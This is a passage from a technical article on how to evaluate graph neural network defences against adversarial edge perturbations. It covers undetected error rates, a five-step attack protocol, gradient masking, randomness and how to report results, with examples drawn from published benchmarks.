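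AUC also doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded. Suppose an attacker changes the edges of 1,000 nodes and the model misclassifies 400 of those nodes. One detector flags all 400 errors and 100 other attacked nodes. A second detector flags 500 attacked nodes that the model still classified correctly. Both have a detection rate of 50%, but the second misses all 400 errors.

The undetected error rate counts only the errors that get past the detector:

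$$\text{undetected error rate} = \frac{\text{attacked inputs that are misclassified and not flagged}}{\text{all attacked inputs}}$$

It can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In this example, the model classified all 1,000 nodes correctly before the attack, and the detector uses the same threshold in both columns.

| | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked nodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
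| Misclassified | 400 | 250 |
| Misclassified and flagged | 250 | 25 |
| Undetected errors | 150 | 225 |
| Undetected error rate | 15.0% | 22.5% |

The adaptive attack causes 50% more undetected errors, even though the classifier's accuracy is 75% instead of 60%, because the attacker gives up some successes against the classifier to avoid the detector. A tester who kept only the attack that fooled the classifier most often would report 15.0% undetected errors and miss the more harmful attack.

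A detector could reach an undetected error rate of zero by flagging everything, so the rate means little without the false alarm rate. The tester should set the threshold on clean data and keep it fixed during every attack. For a purifier or student that raises no alarms, every error is undetected, so the undetected error rate is 100% minus robust accuracy.

### A test in five steps

The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding. If a defence fails an early test, the later ones are unnecessary, but passing an early test is weak evidence that the defence works.

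#### 1. Measure an undefended baseline

The baseline should have the same architecture, training data and test nodes as the defended model, and be tuned just as carefully. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* found that tuning GIN, another GNN, changed one poisoning attack's success rate by an average of 15.3 percentage points. An MLP is a useful second baseline, because an edge defence that does worse than an MLP isn't worth running.

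The test nodes should be absent from the training graph. Otherwise, as *EvA* points out, a model could appear perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph.

#### 2. Make random changes

An optimised attack can be compared with a simple one, such as DICE or L¹D-RND. If the simple attack does as much damage, the optimised attack is probably failing to adapt, and its low success rate is little evidence that the defence is robust. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* introduces L¹D-RND, which chooses edges from node degrees and features without using a model. It was the most successful of seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion settings with a defence.

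#### 3. Transfer attacks from another model

The tester attacks an ordinary GCN and runs the defended model on the resulting graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues also offer the graphs from their own attacks as a minimum test for new defences. The graphs designed to attack ProGNN work especially well against other defences.

If any of these graphs removes the defence's advantage, the tester can stop. But SVD-GCN would have partly passed this test if the collection had left out the graphs designed against it.

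#### 4. Attack the classifier directly

The attacker now uses the deployed classifier's weights, but ignores any detector or purifier around it. For a global attack, the tester can use PGD or PR-BCD. For a single target, Mujkanovic and colleagues often got the best results from a greedy brute-force search. The search tries every edge change that touches the target or one of its neighbours, keeps the most harmful one, and repeats. For a Cora node with four neighbours, each round takes about 13,500 model evaluations.

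An attack's strength depends heavily on its loss function. Cross-entropy rewards an attacker for making wrong predictions worse. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the loss, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 adds only 0.4, even though only the second change can flip a prediction. A loss based on the margin between the true class and the strongest wrong class largely avoids this problem. Passing the margin through a tanh function also stops a global attack from using its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. In *EvA*, replacing cross-entropy with accuracy as the objective lowered CoraML accuracy from 72.5% to 53.0% at the same 5% budget.

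#### 5. Attack the whole system

The last attack includes the defence in its objective. For a detector with score $s_v$ and threshold $t$, the attacker wants as many undetected errors as possible:

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\,\in\,\Phi(A)} \;\sum_{v} \mathbb{1}\big[f(\tilde{A},X)_v \neq y_v\big]\;\mathbb{1}\big[s_v(\tilde{A}) \le t\big]$$

Each term is 1 if the model misclassifies node $v$ and the detector doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. A genetic search such as EvA could maximise this count directly. A gradient attack needs a smooth substitute, such as the penalty on detector scores in GOOD-AT's adaptive test. An attack on a single target needs a smooth objective even with a genetic search, because the count stays at zero until the attack succeeds and so can't guide the search.

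For a purifier $r$, the attacker maximises the classifier's loss on the repaired graph:

$$\max_{\tilde{A}\,\in\,\Phi(A)} \;\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f(r(\tilde{A}),X),\,y\big)$$

Xue and colleagues define their white-box attacker this way, and Lee and Park tested GPR-GAE against such an attacker. They left out Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and GOOD-AT because those three delete edges outright or use other steps that block direct gradient attacks. However, adaptive attacks on all three already existed, so Lee and Park could have tested those too.

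An attack on a distilled student should target every input the student reads. If the student reads only features, the attack should change those features. If the student also reads position features, the test should recompute them after each edge change. If the defence raises an alarm when the student and the GNN disagree, the attack's objective should include both models.

After all five steps, the tester keeps the most harmful result at each budget. An attacker with a larger budget can always choose to make fewer changes, so the robustness curve should never rise as the budget grows.

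### Checking for hidden gradients and randomness

A gradient attack can fail because the model is robust or because the defence hides the gradients, as defensive distillation did. The gradients may be hidden if an attack that doesn't use them does more damage than PGD. They may also be hidden if a transferred attack does more damage than a direct one, since an attacker with full access could also have used the transferred graph. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' comparison of global attacks, the adaptive attack was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases.

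Hard cut-offs often keep a gradient-based attack from finding changes that could work. GNNGuard removes an edge when the similarity of its two nodes falls below 0.1, which makes the edge's gradient zero. But in later layers that similarity depends on the rest of the graph, so other changes could bring the edge back. The attack has to rearrange or remove the cut-off to find these combinations of changes.

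Foth and colleagues give three rules for replacing a component that blocks gradients. The substitute should give the same output as the original on any real graph, change continuously between graphs, and take little extra computation. For example, one of their models has a separate learned vector for each node degree. If the attack gives a node a degree of 3.4, the substitute mixes 60% of the vector for degree 3 with 40% of the vector for degree 4. The substitute is used only to search for an attack, and the final measurement must use the original defence.

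Numerical problems can also hide gradients. GNNGuard's code uses a constant of 0.000001 to avoid dividing by very small numbers, and Mujkanovic and colleagues raised it to 0.01 during the attack to keep the gradients stable.

Running a gradient attack for longer is not enough to test a defence. In *EvA*'s experiments, the gradient attack PR-BCD barely improved with more steps or memory, while EvA's genetic search kept finding more harmful graphs. Gradients describe the effect of one edge at a time, but two changes together can have the opposite effect to what their separate gradients suggest. With up to ten changes per target on CoraML, the PR-BCD attack failed on 16 nodes and EvA's failed on two. PR-BCD was better when only one change was allowed, so it makes sense to run both attacks.

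If a defence randomly samples new copies of the graph for every prediction, the attack's objective changes from step to step even when the graph doesn't. Mujkanovic and colleagues made the search less noisy by keeping the random seed fixed while attacking GRAND's training. But their first attacks on ProGNN worked only if the victim trained with the same seed as the attacker's copy of the model. They largely solved this by choosing among several copies with different seeds at each step.

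For a smoothed model, EvA reuses the random copies and resamples only the edges that the attack has changed. The final test should draw new random numbers and repeat the prediction many times, whatever method the search uses. If a defence classifies an attacked input correctly in 90% of independent runs, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one wrong prediction. The tester should therefore also state how many attempts the system allows.

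### What the results should include

Evaluations should report clean accuracy alongside every robustness figure. On Chameleon, a graph with low homophily, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no edge attack in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* succeeded. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classifies correctly, so the zero success rate doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost by discarding the edges.

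Results for a detector should also include the false alarm rate at the threshold used in the attack. For a purifier, the closest equivalent is the share of genuine edges it deletes.

The report should give robust accuracy for a range of budgets, from no changes up to the point where an MLP does better, along with what each budget is a percentage of.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* found that attacks on undefended models fooled only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets in homophilic graphs, while Mujkanovic and colleagues found that targeted attacks succeeded about equally often at every degree. The difference probably comes from the attack budgets. The benchmark allowed one to five changes per target, whatever its degree, but Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed more changes for nodes with more edges. Five changes can overwhelm a node with two edges but are a small part of the neighbourhood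 of a node with 50. The right kind of budget for a deployer's test is the one that matches the limits on a real attacker.

Homophily can change which attack is strongest. On Chameleon, one change from Nettack fooled an undefended GCN on 3.1% of targets, while one change from FGA fooled it on 62.4%. A defence tested there only against Nettack would appear effective even if it did nothing.

A single data split isn't enough either, because results can vary widely. L¹D-RND's success rate against the GCN on Chameleon averaged 21.9%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Five splits are common in this literature, and an evaluation should report the variation as well as the mean.

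The report should give the running times of the defence and the attacks. The benchmark stopped any run that took more than 120 hours. On OGB-arXiv, only three of its seven attacks could finish a full evaluation, and only on two undefended models.

### Small graphs and changed classes

Mujkanovic and colleagues' versions of Cora ML and Citeseer have 2,485 and 2,110 nodes, with about four edges per node. Most edges join nodes of the same class, a property called homophily. A payment network may have millions of accounts, some with thousands of connections, and different patterns of homophily. The best defence differed even between the two citation graphs, with GRAND doing better on Citeseer than on Cora ML.

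A model can look robust on a larger graph because the attacker's search is harder. On OGB-arXiv, EvA lowered accuracy to 65.2% with a 5% budget. When it split the test nodes into groups and attacked one group at a time, accuracy fell to 51.6%. The model and budget were the same, so the 13.6-point difference came entirely from a better search.

Even a small budget can change the true class of a node with few edges, as in the earlier example of the paper with two citations. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* handles this by treating a reference classifier's output as the correct answer. A changed graph counts as adversarial only if the model was right on the clean graph, the reference classifier's output stays the same and the model's prediction changes.

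The reference is easiest to define on synthetic graphs, where the experimenters know the probabilities that generated the data. Suppose there are two equally large classes, and two nodes of the same class are four times as likely to share an edge as two nodes of different classes. If edges are rare and we know the neighbours' classes, the log-odds that a node belongs to class A are approximately

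$$\text{feature evidence} + (n_A - n_B)\ln 4$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class. Take a node with two neighbours in class A and feature evidence of 1. Its log-odds are 3.8, so A is very likely. If the attacker adds two neighbours from class B, the log-odds fall to 1 and A is still the better answer. If the attacker adds four, which Nettack's budget of degree plus two allows, the log-odds are −1.8 and B is now more likely.

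On such graphs, much of the robustness that standard tests measured was over-robustness, meaning that the model kept its old prediction after the right answer had changed. Combining the GNNs with label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy or robustness to genuinely adversarial changes.

On real graphs, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so a tester can't locate the point where the true class changes. Limiting how much each node's degree can grow reduces this problem. *EvA* caps this growth at 50% in some tests, so a node with two edges can gain only one. In the example, the log-odds would stay at 2.4 and the old label would still be a fair test of the model.
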